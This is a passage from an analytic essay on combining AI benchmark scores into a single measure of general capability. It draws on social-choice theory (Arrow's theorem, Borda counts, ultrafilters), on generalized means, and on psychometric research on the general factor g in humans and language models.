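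Errors of that size are puzzling. In a related experiment, Colombo and colleagues measured error as the share of pairs ranked in the wrong order, and by that measure a random ranking has an error of only about 50 percent. Magnifying one task can at most make that task decide the whole ranking, so an error of 90 percent would require the task to rank the systems almost backwards. Even if this figure is wrong, any task will dominate an average if its unit is large enough.

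The choice also affected real results, though less strongly. On XTREME, a set of language tests covering many languages, the system in third place by average score came sixth by ranks. On GLUE, a set of nine English tasks, the top three of 105 systems were the same by both methods.

### Arrow's theorem with domains as voters

Ranks create a different problem, which the economist Kenneth Arrow identified in 1950. He proved that no method of combining voters' rankings of three or more candidates can meet five reasonable conditions. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, apply the theorem to benchmarks. If each domain is a voter and each mind a candidate, the conditions are as follows:

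| Condition | What it requires | A method that gives it up |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted inputs | The method handles every possible combination of rankings | A majority vote that accepts only certain patterns |
| A full ordering | The result compares every pair of minds and is consistent | An ordinary majority vote, or dominance |
| Agreement (weak Pareto) | A mind that ranks above another in every domain ranks above it overall | A ranking fixed in advance |
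| Independence | The order of two minds depends only on how each domain orders those two | The Borda count |
| No dictator | No single domain always decides | Using one domain and ignoring the rest |

Minds A, B and C illustrate two of these failures. In a majority vote, B beats C in both domains, while A ties with each of them. This ranking is inconsistent, because if A ties with B, it should also beat C. The Borda count avoids this problem but breaks independence. When A and B are alone, each has one first place and one second place, so they tie. Adding C pushes A down to third in spatial tasks, and B takes the lead.

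Both failures are common in practice. Gordienko and colleagues examined HELM MMLU, which records the accuracy and efficiency of 23 language models in 57 subjects. In formal logic, a majority of three measures (accuracy, speed and brevity) put GPT-4 above Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 above GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 above GPT-4. They found cycles like this in 51 of the 57 subjects. In 44 subjects, adding one model to a ranking by average rank reversed the order of two others. In world history, adding Llama-2, the least accurate model in the comparison, moved Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth. The measures here include speed and brevity, which often conflict with accuracy, so tests of ability might produce fewer cycles.

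Gordienko and colleagues prefer to restrict the inputs. Majority votes are consistent if one can arrange the models on a line so that every measure ranks one position highest and ranks models lower the further they are from it on either side. Such an arrangement existed in every subject for 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures they tested. Checking for one is useful, but a designer can't count on a new set of tests passing.

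Other researchers give up the full ordering. Lanctot and colleagues favour maximal lotteries, which give each candidate a probability of winning instead of a fixed place. In the formal logic cycle, each of the three models would get a probability of one third. A benchmark can also leave some pairs unranked, though *Partial Rankings of Optimizers* (2024) observes that benchmark designers usually aim for a complete order despite Arrow's theorem.

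Sen proved in 1970 that Arrow's impossibility theorem still holds when the intervals on each voter's scale are known but the units of different voters can't be compared. The same applies to domains, so a weighted sum of equal-interval scores needs a reason to treat a point in one domain as worth a certain number of points in another.

### Elections among infinitely many environments

Arrow's theorem also assumes a finite number of voters. Samuel Alexander's *Intelligence via ultrafilters* avoids the theorem by using infinitely many environments as voters. Each environment votes for whichever of two agents earns more reward in it, regardless of the margin. Alexander justifies ignoring the margin by pointing to the problem of units, since for every environment there is another that is identical except that all its rewards are 10,000 times larger.

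The ultrafilter that picks the winning groups of environments follows four rules:

- The empty group never wins.
- A winning group still wins if more environments join it.
- The overlap of two winning groups also wins.
- For any group, either that group or the group of all other environments wins.

The third rule prevents cycles. If one agent beats a second throughout one winning group, and the second beats a third throughout another, then the first beats the third everywhere the two groups overlap. The overlap is also a winning group, so the first agent ranks above the third. With ten domains, the same rules would produce a dictator, because the overlaps of winning groups would shrink to a single domain. With infinitely many environments, the overlaps need not shrink to a single environment.

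Mathematicians can prove that ultrafilters without a dictator exist, but nobody can write one down. The method can also fail to reward breadth, which is a serious flaw in a measure of general intelligence. Suppose one agent does well in environments whose first observation is an even number, and another does well in those where it is odd. A third agent checks the first observation and then copies whichever agent does well in that kind of environment. A weighted sum over all these environments would rank the third agent highest. Alexander proves that his vote instead makes it exactly as intelligent as one of the two agents it copies, because either the even environments or the odd ones form a winning group and the others don't affect the result. *Representation and Invariance in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses the vote for the limited reason that theorems about it are easier to prove than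 theorems about Legg and Hutter's sum.

### Geometric and generalized means

A geometric mean uses the size of the scores, but changing the units doesn't change the ranking. A's mean is √(8 × 2) = 4 and B's is √(4 × 5) ≈ 4.47, so B leads. Doubling all the spatial scores multiplies both means by √2, so B stays ahead by the same ratio. Weights also have the same meaning in any units, because they are exponents on the scores. A leads if language has more than about 57 percent of the weight.

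This stability requires a true zero in every domain. If the test designer adds 5 points to every spatial score, A's geometric mean rises to 7.48 and B's to only 6.32. Few tests have an obvious zero. On a multiple-choice test with four options per question, for example, someone who knows nothing scores about 25 percent by guessing.

The geometric mean also determines whether a high score on one task can make up for a low score on another, a question *Vote'n'Rank* (2022) raises about benchmarks. Doubling one score offsets halving another, so each further point lost in a weak domain lowers the mean by more than the one before, and no score elsewhere can offset a zero.

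Fares Fourati, in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, treats the geometric mean as one case of a more general formula:

generalized mean = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) ÷ n)^(1/p)

When p is 1, this is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and as p falls further it approaches the lowest score. Fourati applied the formula to the ten domain scores of Hendrycks and colleagues, using a version of the scores in which GPT-5's average is 58 percent instead of 57. The table also includes minds A and B.

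| p | Mind A | Mind B | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (arithmetic mean) | 5.00 | 4.50 | 27% | 58% |
| 0.5 | 4.50 | 4.49 | 16% | 50% |
| 0 (geometric mean) | 4.00 | 4.47 | 0% | 16% |
| −1 (harmonic mean) | 3.20 | 4.44 | 0% | 0% |

A single near-zero score can affect a geometric mean more than all the other scores combined. GPT-5 scores zero for memory storage, and its geometric mean is 16 percent only because Fourati replaces zeros with 0.000001 to keep the formula working. Using a number a thousand times smaller would halve the result to 8 percent. If GPT-5 scored 30 percent for memory storage, its average would rise by 3 points, but its geometric mean would rise from 16 to about 55 percent.

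Fourati's proposed measure averages the results for all values of p from −1 to 1, which gives GPT-4 7 percent and GPT-5 24 percent. This avoids choosing a single p, but someone still has to choose the range, and only the geometric mean gives comparisons that don't depend on the units. Fourati supports the measure by noting that 24 percent is closer than 58 percent to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles. Two versions of GPT-5 scored about 10 and 18 percent on it. This is weak evidence, because a percentage point on one test needn't represent the same amount of ability as a point on the other.

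### Do any AI measures have equal intervals?

Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, accepts that a model with a higher score is probably more capable. But he argues that no score shows how much more capable it is, or how fast AI is improving. For that, the score would have to closely match the ability it measures, and that ability would have to closely match what people care about. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test, for example, isn't 50 percent better at maths than someone who gets 4.

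Lewis grants that some measures have real units, but he doesn't think these are units of capability. Chess ratings, for example, can be converted into strengths with a true zero, where doubling a player's strength doubles the odds of winning. But a program that beats another 999 times out of 1,000 in coding contests isn't 1,000 times better at coding.

The intervals between scores on the Epoch index come from its formula, which treats the step from 50 to 88 percent on a benchmark as twice the step from 27 to 50. A straight line would make it about 1.65 times as large, and Lewis points out that Ho and colleagues found that a straight line with cut-off ends fits the data about equally well. Lewis considers this a minor problem, since the broad trend would remain. He is more worried about the formula's assumption that the curve has the same shape for every benchmark, without which the data determine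 only the order of the scores.

METR's time horizons have a true zero and a familiar unit, but treating capability as proportional to them leads to an odd conclusion. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719, so the step between these two versions would be larger than all earlier progress in AI. Lewis suggests that human working time grows exponentially with difficulty, in which case steady gains in ability would produce exponential growth in the horizon.

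In the LessWrong discussion of the essay, some readers defended particular units. One proposed taking the logarithm of the time horizon, which makes the trend roughly straight. Lewis answered that a straight line is convenient for a graph but doesn't show whether capability follows the horizon or its logarithm. Another reader saw the agreement between the Epoch index and time horizons as partial validation. Lewis accepted it as evidence that some models are more capable in general, which supports the ranking of models but not the size of the gaps between their scores.

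Vaintrob (2026) had made a similar criticism in February, in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, but was less concerned about time horizons because they estimate a quantity that exists outside the test. She doubts that combining many benchmarks cancels out their distortions, since twenty overlapping benchmarks might provide only about three independent pieces of evidence.

A commenter on Lewis's essay also questioned his comparison with temperature. Different kinds of thermometer give scales that each look linear but agree only at the points where their makers calibrate them to match. Physicists still settled on a common scale, so the commenter suggested that the lack of one for AI may be temporary. Lewis is somewhat hopeful too, but he thinks AI has fewer fixed points to check a scale against than temperature, which has freezing and boiling.

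Lewis is mainly concerned with rates of progress, but his argument also applies to adding domains, because a sum treats every point in a domain as equally valuable. Rough knowledge of the intervals can still be enough for some comparisons. Lewis accepts that people can compare gaps of very different sizes, such as the gap in democracy between the United States and North Korea and the smaller one between Iceland and the United States. Such rough knowledge would keep A ahead of C, as rough agreement on the weights did, but an error of just over a third could put B ahead of A.

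## Do human test scores show one ability or several?

The choice of domains, weights and units matters less when the same minds do well in every domain. This is roughly true of people. Those who score well on one mental test tend to score well on others, even if the tests look nothing alike. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold, because the correlations between tests are all positive. They have found it so often that few dispute it, but they disagree about whether it is caused by one general ability, called g, or by several abilities that tend to go together.

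### Spearman's schoolboys

Charles Spearman (1904), in *General Intelligence*, compared boys at a preparatory school on four subjects, on how finely they could tell musical notes apart, and on musical talent. He found these correlations:

| | Classics | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.83 | | | | |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | | | |
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | | |
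| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

The correlations average 0.61. Every other subject correlates most strongly with classics, and the correlations mostly shrink towards the bottom and right of the table. Spearman concluded that all six activities draw on one common ability, with classics drawing on it the most and music the least.

This idea can be tested against the data. Each activity has a loading, which is its correlation with the common ability. If two activities share nothing else, their correlation should equal the product of their loadings. Classics has a loading of about 0.96 and French 0.88, which predicts a correlation of 0.84, and Spearman observed 0.83. For pitch and music, the loadings of 0.67 and 0.65 predict 0.44, and he observed 0.40. So one loading per activity reproduces the table fairly well.

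The evidence was thin, however. The correlations for pitch and music came from only 22 boys. After correcting for measurement error, Spearman estimated a correlation of 1.00 between what the school subjects have in common and what pitch and music have in common, and concluded that the two were identical. That figure was the average of two estimates, 0.96 and 1.04, although no true correlation can exceed 1. His data also contained a sign of narrower abilities. What two Latin exercises had in common correlated only 0.86 with what two French exercises had in common, so each language involved some skill that the other didn't.

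### Extracting a general factor

Psychologists now often extract g with a method called principal component analysis. They first put all the tests on the same scale, so that each has the same spread of scores. Then they look for the weighted sum of the scores that captures as much as possible of the differences between people. This sum is the first principal component. If each pair of n tests has the same correlation r, the component's share of the total variation is

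(1 + (n − 1)r) ÷ n

If four tests all correlate 0.5 with one another, their first principal component accounts for 62.5 percent of the variation in scores. For twenty tests that correlate 0.4, it accounts for 43 percent. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) gives 40 to 60 percent as the typical range for people. The remaining variation, about half, comes from narrower abilities, skills that only one test requires, and chance.

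Some tests correlate with g much more strongly than others. These correlations, called loadings, usually lie between 0.1 and 0.9 and average about 0.6. Raven's matrices, the pattern puzzles that Hendrycks and colleagues use to test AI systems, have a loading of around 0.8. Repeating a list of digits backwards has a higher loading than repeating it forwards. Tests of rote memory have lower loadings than many reasoning tests that are just as hard.

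A person's g score is a position relative to other people who took the tests, so someone who was the only person ever tested would have no g score. This makes g unlike optimization power, which can be defined for a single mind. The percentages attributed to g also describe differences within a group, so they don't mean that half of someone's intelligence consists of g.

### Why the weights hardly matter

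Spearman later argued that the content of a test makes little difference, because every mental test measures g to some extent. He called this the indifference of the indicator. Adding up scores on many tests accumulates whatever they all measure, while the parts specific to each test tend to cancel out. Suppose all tests correlate 0.5 with each other and share nothing except g. The totals of two sets of four tests with no test in common then correlate 0.80. With sixteen tests in each set, the correlation rises to 0.94.

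The same reasoning applies to weights. The statistician Samuel Wilks worked out the mathematics in *Weighting systems for linear functions of correlated variables* (1938). Suppose one designer gives four tests the weights 4, 3, 2 and 1, and another gives them 1, 2, 3 and 4. If each pair of tests has the correlation r, the two totals correlate at

(20(1 − r) + 100r) ÷ (30(1 − r) + 100r)

The 20 comes from multiplying the two designers' weights test by test and adding the results (4 × 1 + 3 × 2 + 2 × 3 + 1 × 4). The 30 is the sum of the squares of either designer's weights, and the 100 is 10 × 10, because each set of weights adds up to 10. As r grows, the terms with 100 dominate, and they are the same in the numerator and denominator.

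The table's last column shows how often the two designers would rank two randomly chosen people in opposite orders, assuming the scores follow bell curves.

| Correlation between each pair of tests | Correlation between the two totals | Pairs of people ranked in opposite orders |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 27% |
| 0.2 | 0.82 | 19% |
| 0.5 | 0.92 | 13% |
| 0.8 | 0.98 | 7% |

Adding tests makes the choice of weights matter less, but only if the tests are correlated. If forty tests all correlate 0.5 with each other and the designers repeat their patterns of weights ten times to cover them, the designers' totals correlate 0.99 and only 4 percent of pairs of people change order. If the forty tests are uncorrelated, the totals correlate only 0.67.

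*In Top-Down Decisions, Weighting Variables does Not Matter* (1998) concludes from Wilks's theorem that selecting from the top of a ranking would pick almost the same people whatever the weights. That is true with many correlated tests. But with four tests that correlate 0.5, weights as different as these still reverse the order of about one in eight pairs of people, which could matter a great deal to those close to a cutoff.

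You also can't tell how much the weights matter from the average correlation between the tests alone. In *Sensitivity of a Linear Composite of Predictor Items to Differential Item Weighting*, Rozeboom (1979) criticized the enthusiasm for equal weights that had followed a theorem by Howard Wainer. He proved that Wainer's assumptions could hold only for three or fewer tests. He agreed that weights usually matter little when there are many similar tests, but showed that the exceptions depend on how the tests cluster.

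An example with two language tests and two spatial tests shows what he meant. Suppose that tests of the same kind correlate 0.9 and tests of different kinds 0.3, so the average over all six pairs is still 0.5. If one designer gives the language tests weights of 4 and 3 and the spatial tests 2 and 1, while another gives the language tests 1 and 2 and the spatial tests 3 and 4, their totals correlate only 0.84. If both designers instead give each kind of test a combined weight of 5 and differ only about which test of each kind counts more, their totals correlate 0.98. Disagreements about weights within a domain therefore matter much less than those between domains.

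### Comparing different sets of tests

Spearman's claim about content needs its own evidence, because psychologists could have built their tests to resemble each other. Researchers can check this directly by giving the same people several sets of tests, extracting a general factor from each set, and seeing whether the factors agree. Wendy Johnson and colleagues did this in 2004 with three sets of tests and found that the factors were completely correlated. *Still just 1 g* (2008) repeated the comparison with five sets. In these studies, most correlations between general factors were between 0.95 and 1.00. The exception was a test made up entirely of matrix puzzles, whose general factor correlated 0.79 to 0.96 with the others. So the tests in a set must be varied before their particular content stops mattering.

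These impressive results concern factors estimated after statistical methods have separated out measurement error and the parts specific to each test. People's actual totals agree less closely. The tests also came from one tradition of mental testing. Kaufman and colleagues (2012) looked beyond it by comparing the general factor in cognitive tests with the general factor in school tests of reading, writing and mathematics, using samples of 2,520 and 4,969 American children and teenagers. The two general factors were highly correlated but not identical. If even schoolwork has a slightly different general factor, we can't assume that g would be the same for tests of cooking, negotiation or navigating at sea.

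### The case for several abilities

The American psychologist Louis Thurstone thought that g had no fundamental psychological meaning. He saw it as only the average of the abilities that a particular set of tests required, so it would change with the tests. During the 1930s he developed methods for finding several factors at once, and he proposed seven primary mental abilities, including verbal comprehension, number skill, spatial visualization and memory.

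Factor analysis can describe the same correlations between test scores with or without a general factor. One can describe a position on a map by its distance north and east, or turn the axes 45 degrees and use northeast and southeast. Psychologists can rotate their factors in the same way, and infinitely many rotations fit the correlations equally well. Thurstone preferred the rotation in which each test depends on as few factors as possible.

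Thurstone first looked for abilities that were independent of each other, but people who did well on his tests of one ability tended to do well on the others, and the tests produced a strong general factor. He later accepted that the abilities were correlated and attributed this to the difficulty of designing a test that requires only one of them. He may have been right, but his explanation also means that his results gave little reason to prefer a theory without g.

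Howard Gardner, whom Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite in their argument against a single score, started from a different kind of evidence. In 1983 he proposed several separate intelligences, and he later settled on a main list of eight: linguistic, logical-mathematical, spatial, musical, bodily-kinesthetic (skill in using one's body), interpersonal (understanding others), intrapersonal (understanding oneself) and naturalistic (recognizing plants, animals and other things in nature). He judged candidates by eight criteria:

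- Brain damage can destroy or spare the ability by itself.
- Some people, such as prodigies and savants, have it to an exceptional degree.
- It has identifiable core operations, such as sensitivity to pitch in music.
- It develops in a distinctive way, from beginner to expert.
- It has a plausible evolutionary history.
- Experiments in psychology support its separateness.
- Test scores support it too.
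- People can encode it in symbols, such as words, numbers or musical notes.

Only one of Gardner's criteria concerns the correlations that led Spearman to g. That isn't necessarily a flaw, because two abilities can depend on different parts of the brain and still be correlated across people. But the criteria can therefore identify eight intelligences without showing that people's scores in them vary independently, which is what matters for weighting.

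In 2006 Beth Visser, Michael Ashton and Philip Vernon gave 200 adults sixteen tests, two for each of Gardner's eight intelligences, and looked for a general factor. The linguistic, logical-mathematical, spatial, naturalistic and interpersonal tests all loaded substantially on it. The loadings were lower for tests that depended more on the senses, movement or personality, such as those of musical and bodily-kinesthetic ability.

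Gardner argued that tests of this kind share a format and all require language and logic, so the correlations may come from the format. A written test of social understanding, for example, may mostly measure reading. His critics answered that many intelligence tests don't use pencil and paper, and that even simple reaction times correlate with scores on conventional tests. The critics have the stronger argument for the more academic abilities. But the weaker loadings for music and movement partly support Gardner, so a measure that included these abilities as full domains would be more sensitive to its weights than one limited to words, numbers and shapes.

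### A hierarchy with g at the top

John Carroll combined the two positions in 1993, after reanalysing more than 460 sets of test results. He arranged abilities in three levels. The lowest has many narrow abilities, such as spelling or mental rotation. These group into a smaller number of broad abilities, such as visual processing and memory, which form the middle level. The broad abilities are also correlated, and the top level, g, represents what they have in common. In this model, two spatial tests correlate with each other more strongly than g alone would predict, because they also share a broad ability.

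The broad abilities are based in large part on the work of Raymond Cattell, a student of Spearman. He distinguished fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, from crystallized intelligence, the knowledge and skills that people accumulate. The two are strongly correlated, but fluid intelligence peaks at around age 20 and then slowly declines, while crystallized intelligence holds steady or grows through adulthood. A 25-year-old and a 60-year-old with the same total score may therefore have quite different strengths.

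Cattell and his student John Horn added further broad abilities but didn't accept a general factor above them. Horn called g a hodgepodge of distinct abilities. Psychologists later merged their list with Carroll's levels to form the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, from which Hendrycks and colleagues took their ten domains. The combined theory includes the broad abilities Thurstone emphasized and the correlations between them that Spearman emphasized. Researchers can therefore use its list of domains without believing that g is a real thing in the brain.

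Reynolds based most of each domain's weight on its g-loading, but loadings depend on whether one measures them for broad abilities or for individual tests. *More than just 1 g* discusses a puzzling result in the data of Kaufman and colleagues, where fluid reasoning was the broad ability closest to g, but the individual tests closest to g were those of crystallized knowledge. Weighting broad abilities by their loadings would therefore favour reasoning, while weighting individual tests by theirs would favour knowledge. Carroll warned that a general factor partly reflects the tests that go into it.

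### Correlations without a common cause

Krakauer distinguishes two meanings of g. Psychometric g is the statistical summary, and almost everyone accepts that it exists. Psychological g is a capacity in the mind that causes the correlations. Spearman compared it to mental energy, and the psychologist Arthur Jensen suggested that it was the speed or efficiency of the nervous system. The statistics can't show that psychological g exists, because any set of tests whose scores all correlate positively yields a general factor, whatever causes those correlations.

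Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that test scores can correlate without a general ability. In his sampling model, the mind has a very large number of small, independent processes, and each test uses some of them. Suppose there are 100 equally important processes and each test uses a random 50. Two tests will share 25 on average, which is half of what each uses, so their scores will correlate about 0.5. A principal component analysis would find a strong general factor, even though the model contains no general ability. Dennis McFarland used computer simulations in *A single g factor is not necessary to simulate positive correlations* to argue that a handful of independent abilities could produce a similar result if each helped with many tests.

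Thomson's model fits the correlations as well as Spearman's does, so choosing between them requires other evidence. Complex tasks tend to have higher loadings, which fits Thomson's model because they presumably use more processes. But his model also suggests that similar tests should correlate most strongly. Repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards are similar tasks but correlate only modestly, while vocabulary and matrix puzzles correlate strongly even though they seem to have nothing in common. Critics also argued that if every task drew on scattered processes, brain damage should cause general impairment, but it often impairs one specific ability.

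Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed a different explanation, called mutualism, in 2006. They suggested that abilities start out uncorrelated in young children and become correlated because each helps the others grow. For example, a child with a good memory learns words faster, and a larger vocabulary makes it easier to follow an argument. Two people could then reach the same high score from different initial advantages. One objection is that scores on the tests with the highest g-loadings also tend to be the most heritable, which is easier to explain if g has a biological basis from the start.

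Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway (2016) revised Thomson's idea in their process overlap theory. They argue that tests share some processes much more than others, especially those that control attention and hold information in mind. Someone with poor attention will fail both verbal and spatial puzzles however good their specific skills are, which could explain why dissimilar reasoning tests correlate strongly. Under this theory, g is still not a single ability, because several processes control attention and different tests use different combinations of them.

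Ranking people doesn't require knowing which explanation is right, because Wilks's result depends only on the correlations. But the explanation affects what we should expect from minds that nobody has tested. If abilities correlate because developing one in childhood helps develop the others, a mind that never had a childhood might lack the correlations. If they correlate because of a bottleneck in attention, a mind without that bottleneck might have very uneven abilities.

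### People with uneven abilities, and other minds

The weights matter more for some people than for others. Suppose someone scores one standard deviation above average (higher than about 84 percent of people) on each of the first two tests and one below average on each of the other two. If all the tests correlate 0.5, the weights 4, 3, 2 and 1 put this person ahead of 69 percent of people, and the weights 1, 2, 3 and 4 put them ahead of only 31 percent. Because the tests are correlated, only about 1 person in 90 would have totals at least that far apart, but the correlations don't show how to rank those people.

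Uneven profiles also seem to be more common among people with high scores. In one study, the average correlation between tests fell from about 0.7 among people with IQs below 78 to about 0.4 among those above 122. At the lower correlation, the two sets of weights above would put 15 percent of pairs in opposite orders, compared with 9 percent at the higher one. Sorting people into groups by their scores could have caused part of the drop in correlation. But in 2009 Elliot Tucker-Drob avoided such groups by fitting one model to everybody, and still found that the general factor accounted for about 75 percent of the variation in seven abilities among adults with very low IQs and about 30 percent among those with very high ones.

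The evidence for g in other animals is mixed. Some studies of mice and primates found a general factor about as strong as the human one, but a review combining many animal studies found an average correlation between abilities of only 0.18. At that level, the two sets of weights would rank about a fifth of all pairs in opposite orders. Factor studies of AI systems have also found one dominant factor. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that this factor appears to reflect model size.

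Even a strong general factor within each kind of mind wouldn't justify comparing different kinds. Suppose language and spatial scores rise together among people, and also among machines, but machines are much better at language and people at spatial tasks. The weights given to the two scores would hardly affect rankings within either group, but they would determine whether a typical person ranked above a typical machine.

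## Do AI systems and humans fit on one scale?

Researchers have used psychologists' methods to test whether abilities correlate across AI models as they do across people, treating each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test.

### A general factor among AI models

Early studies reached different conclusions. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed 29 language models, nine of them versions of GPT-3, on 27 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56, and three factors (comprehension, reasoning, and predicting the next word of a text) accounted for 82 percent of the variation. Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning but worse at predicting text, so the same training may raise one ability and lower another. The statistical fit was poor because there were so few models, but a second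 method better suited to small samples grouped the tasks in much the same way.

In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) found one dominant general factor in the models' test scores. They took 3,862 models from a public leaderboard, removed near-copies, and kept 591. On 12 tests of knowledge, reading, mathematics and reasoning, the average correlation between tests was 0.73, and the general factor accounted for 66 percent of the variation in scores. For people, they give the usual figures as 0.45 to 0.50 for the average correlation and 40 to 50 percent for the general factor.

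Part of this difference comes from the tests. Half of them had 300 questions or more, and long tests give more reliable scores. Tests that long would tire people but not models. On six short tests, the average correlation fell to 0.63. The tests were also alike, since none was spatial and the three knowledge tests correlated at 0.98 or more, which made them nearly the same test.

Later studies of capability mostly found a dominant factor too. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks with at least five models in common. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories, so results in one category predict results in another almost as well as they predict other results in the same category. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh analysed 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks in *A Neuropsychologically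 Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (March 2026). One factor accounted for 75 percent of the variation, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it. Krumdick and colleagues found that one factor explained almost 70 percent of the variation in their data, but up to three components were larger than random data would produce, so they used three abilities for their predictions.

In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) compared six possible structures of ability, using more than 4,000 models' answers to questions from six benchmarks. The structures included a single ability, a separate ability for each benchmark, and a general factor with a smaller factor for each benchmark. The researchers preferred the general factor with smaller factors. When they compared a right answer with a wrong one, neither used to fit the model, this structure predicted a higher chance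 of success for the right one 95 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent for a single ability. Separate abilities did equally well on this measure, but that structure doesn't account for the correlations between benchmarks. The smaller factors are hard to interpret, because flexible structures still fitted well after the researchers assigned questions to benchmarks at random.

A strong general factor doesn't determine which model ranks first. Hardy and colleagues ranked the models on the general factor and compared that ranking with the leaderboard. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.86, and about 90 percent of the models in the top tenth stayed there. But only one of the roughly 40 models in the leaderboard's top 1 percent stayed in the top 1 percent.

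### Claudiness

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a principal component analysis of the scores behind Epoch's index. The first component, the general factor, captured about half the variation and had a positive weight for every benchmark. The second was only slightly larger than chance would produce. It had high weights for benchmarks in which a model works through long tasks on a computer, and negative weights for some tests of vision and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on this second component were all versions of Claude, and the five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI. Claude Fable 5.1's lead over GPT-6 Astra on Epoch's later software index fits this pattern.

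Epoch AI offers two explanations for the large first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well models do at tasks that look unrelated. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers improve all of them at once because customers want models that can do everything. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Claudiness is weak evidence for the contingent explanation, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models didn't become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product.

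Other evidence suggests that these profiles depend on developers' choices. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) measures how far a model's score on one benchmark is above or below the score predicted from another. Anthropic's models moved away from the general trend three times and each time returned to it within one release.

The difference between the two worlds matters most for domains that nobody has trained for or tested. In a deep world, a model with a high general score should do well in those domains too. *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems* (2026) partly tests this. It estimates two general abilities for each AI system from the system's results on other benchmarks, then uses them to predict its accuracy on new ones. The two abilities explained 22 percent of the differences between systems, or 39 percent when estimated from Epoch's data. General scores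 therefore help predict results on an unfamiliar test but leave most of the differences unexplained, at least with data this sparse.

### Models of different ages and sizes

Time alone could produce much of the general factor. Later models outperform earlier ones at nearly everything, so any two skills that developers improved over the same years will correlate, even if they are otherwise unrelated. In Krakauer's data, release date accounts for 47 percent of the variation in scores on GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and 72 percent on GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions). If the two benchmarks had only this trend in common, their scores would still correlate at √(0.47 × 0.72) ≈ 0.58, higher than the typical correlation between two human mental tests.

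Larger models also tend to score higher on the general factor. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between this score and a model's number of parameters, the values it learns in training.

To see what is left without these trends, Krakauer and *One Capability or Many?* (2026) adjusted the scores for release date, and Kearns adjusted them for size.

| Study | Trend removed | What it measured | Before | After |
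|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | Release date | First component's share of all variation, 5 benchmarks | 90% | 77% |
| *One Capability or Many?* | Release date | First factor's share of the variation that benchmarks have in common | 74.5% | 59.6% |
| Kearns | Model size | Average correlation between 19 tasks | 0.64 | 0.48 |

Most of the general factor remains in all three. How much is lost depends partly on what counts as one model. The drop in *One Capability or Many?* is 15 points if each configuration of a model counts as a separate test-taker, and 24 points if each base model counts only once.

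Kearns argues that the dominant factor in his data was mainly a stand-in for size, but his results only partly support this. The factor accounted for 72 percent of what the tasks had in common. It split into two factors of 41 and 37 percent when he rescaled the scores to fit an S-shaped curve, before he added size to the calculation. Both new factors still rose with size.

It is also unclear whether researchers should adjust the correlations for size and date. If a larger network makes a model better at everything, size is a cause of general ability, and adjusting for it hides part of what the researcher wants to measure. The right choice depends on which models are being compared. The unadjusted correlations are appropriate for comparing a 2023 model with a 2026 model, and the weights will seldom change that ranking. Researchers ranking models released in the same month should use only the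 correlations among models from around that time.

There is little evidence about models released around the same time. Krakauer divided his models into four periods and analysed four benchmarks in each. The first component accounted for 79 percent of the variation up to early 2023, 92 percent over the following year, 80 percent in mid-2024, and 64 percent from September 2024, when models trained to reason at length appeared. He interprets the fall as growing specialization. But the periods contain only 3, 8, 7 and 4 models. Three points always lie in a plane, so with three models two components account for all the variation, and the first would account for at least half of it even if the scores were random.

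Krakauer also subtracted the first component from the scores of all his models on five benchmarks. Seven of the ten remaining correlations between benchmarks were negative, with an average of −0.24. The subtraction probably produced most of this negative correlation, which he treats as a sign of specialization beneath the general factor. The component weights the five benchmarks almost equally, so removing it leaves each model's scores roughly relative to its own average. A model that is above its average on one benchmark must be below it on another. With five benchmarks, this alone gives an average correlation of about −0.25. The pairs that stayed positive are more informative. Graduate-level science correlated positively with competition mathematics, as did school mathematics with coding.

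More data haven't settled the matter. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) finds a correlation of 0.88 between capability and release date across 757 models. But different models took different tests, and too few results overlapped to tell whether one dimension or several explained the remaining variation. Epoch AI similarly cautions about its own correlations, since benchmarks whose results span many years will tend to agree with each other.

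Another problem is that many models on public leaderboards are modified versions of the same base model, so a few base models can supply hundreds of similar results. *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* allows for this in an analysis of more than 1,500 models on six benchmarks. It identifies three abilities, with general problem-solving supporting instruction-following, which in turn supports mathematical reasoning.

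Even unrelated models learn from much of the same internet text. If every developer uses roughly the same mixture of training data, more training will improve the same skills in similar proportions, and the skills will correlate because of that mixture. A model trained on a very different mixture might have a different pattern of skills.

### Safety tests need three factors

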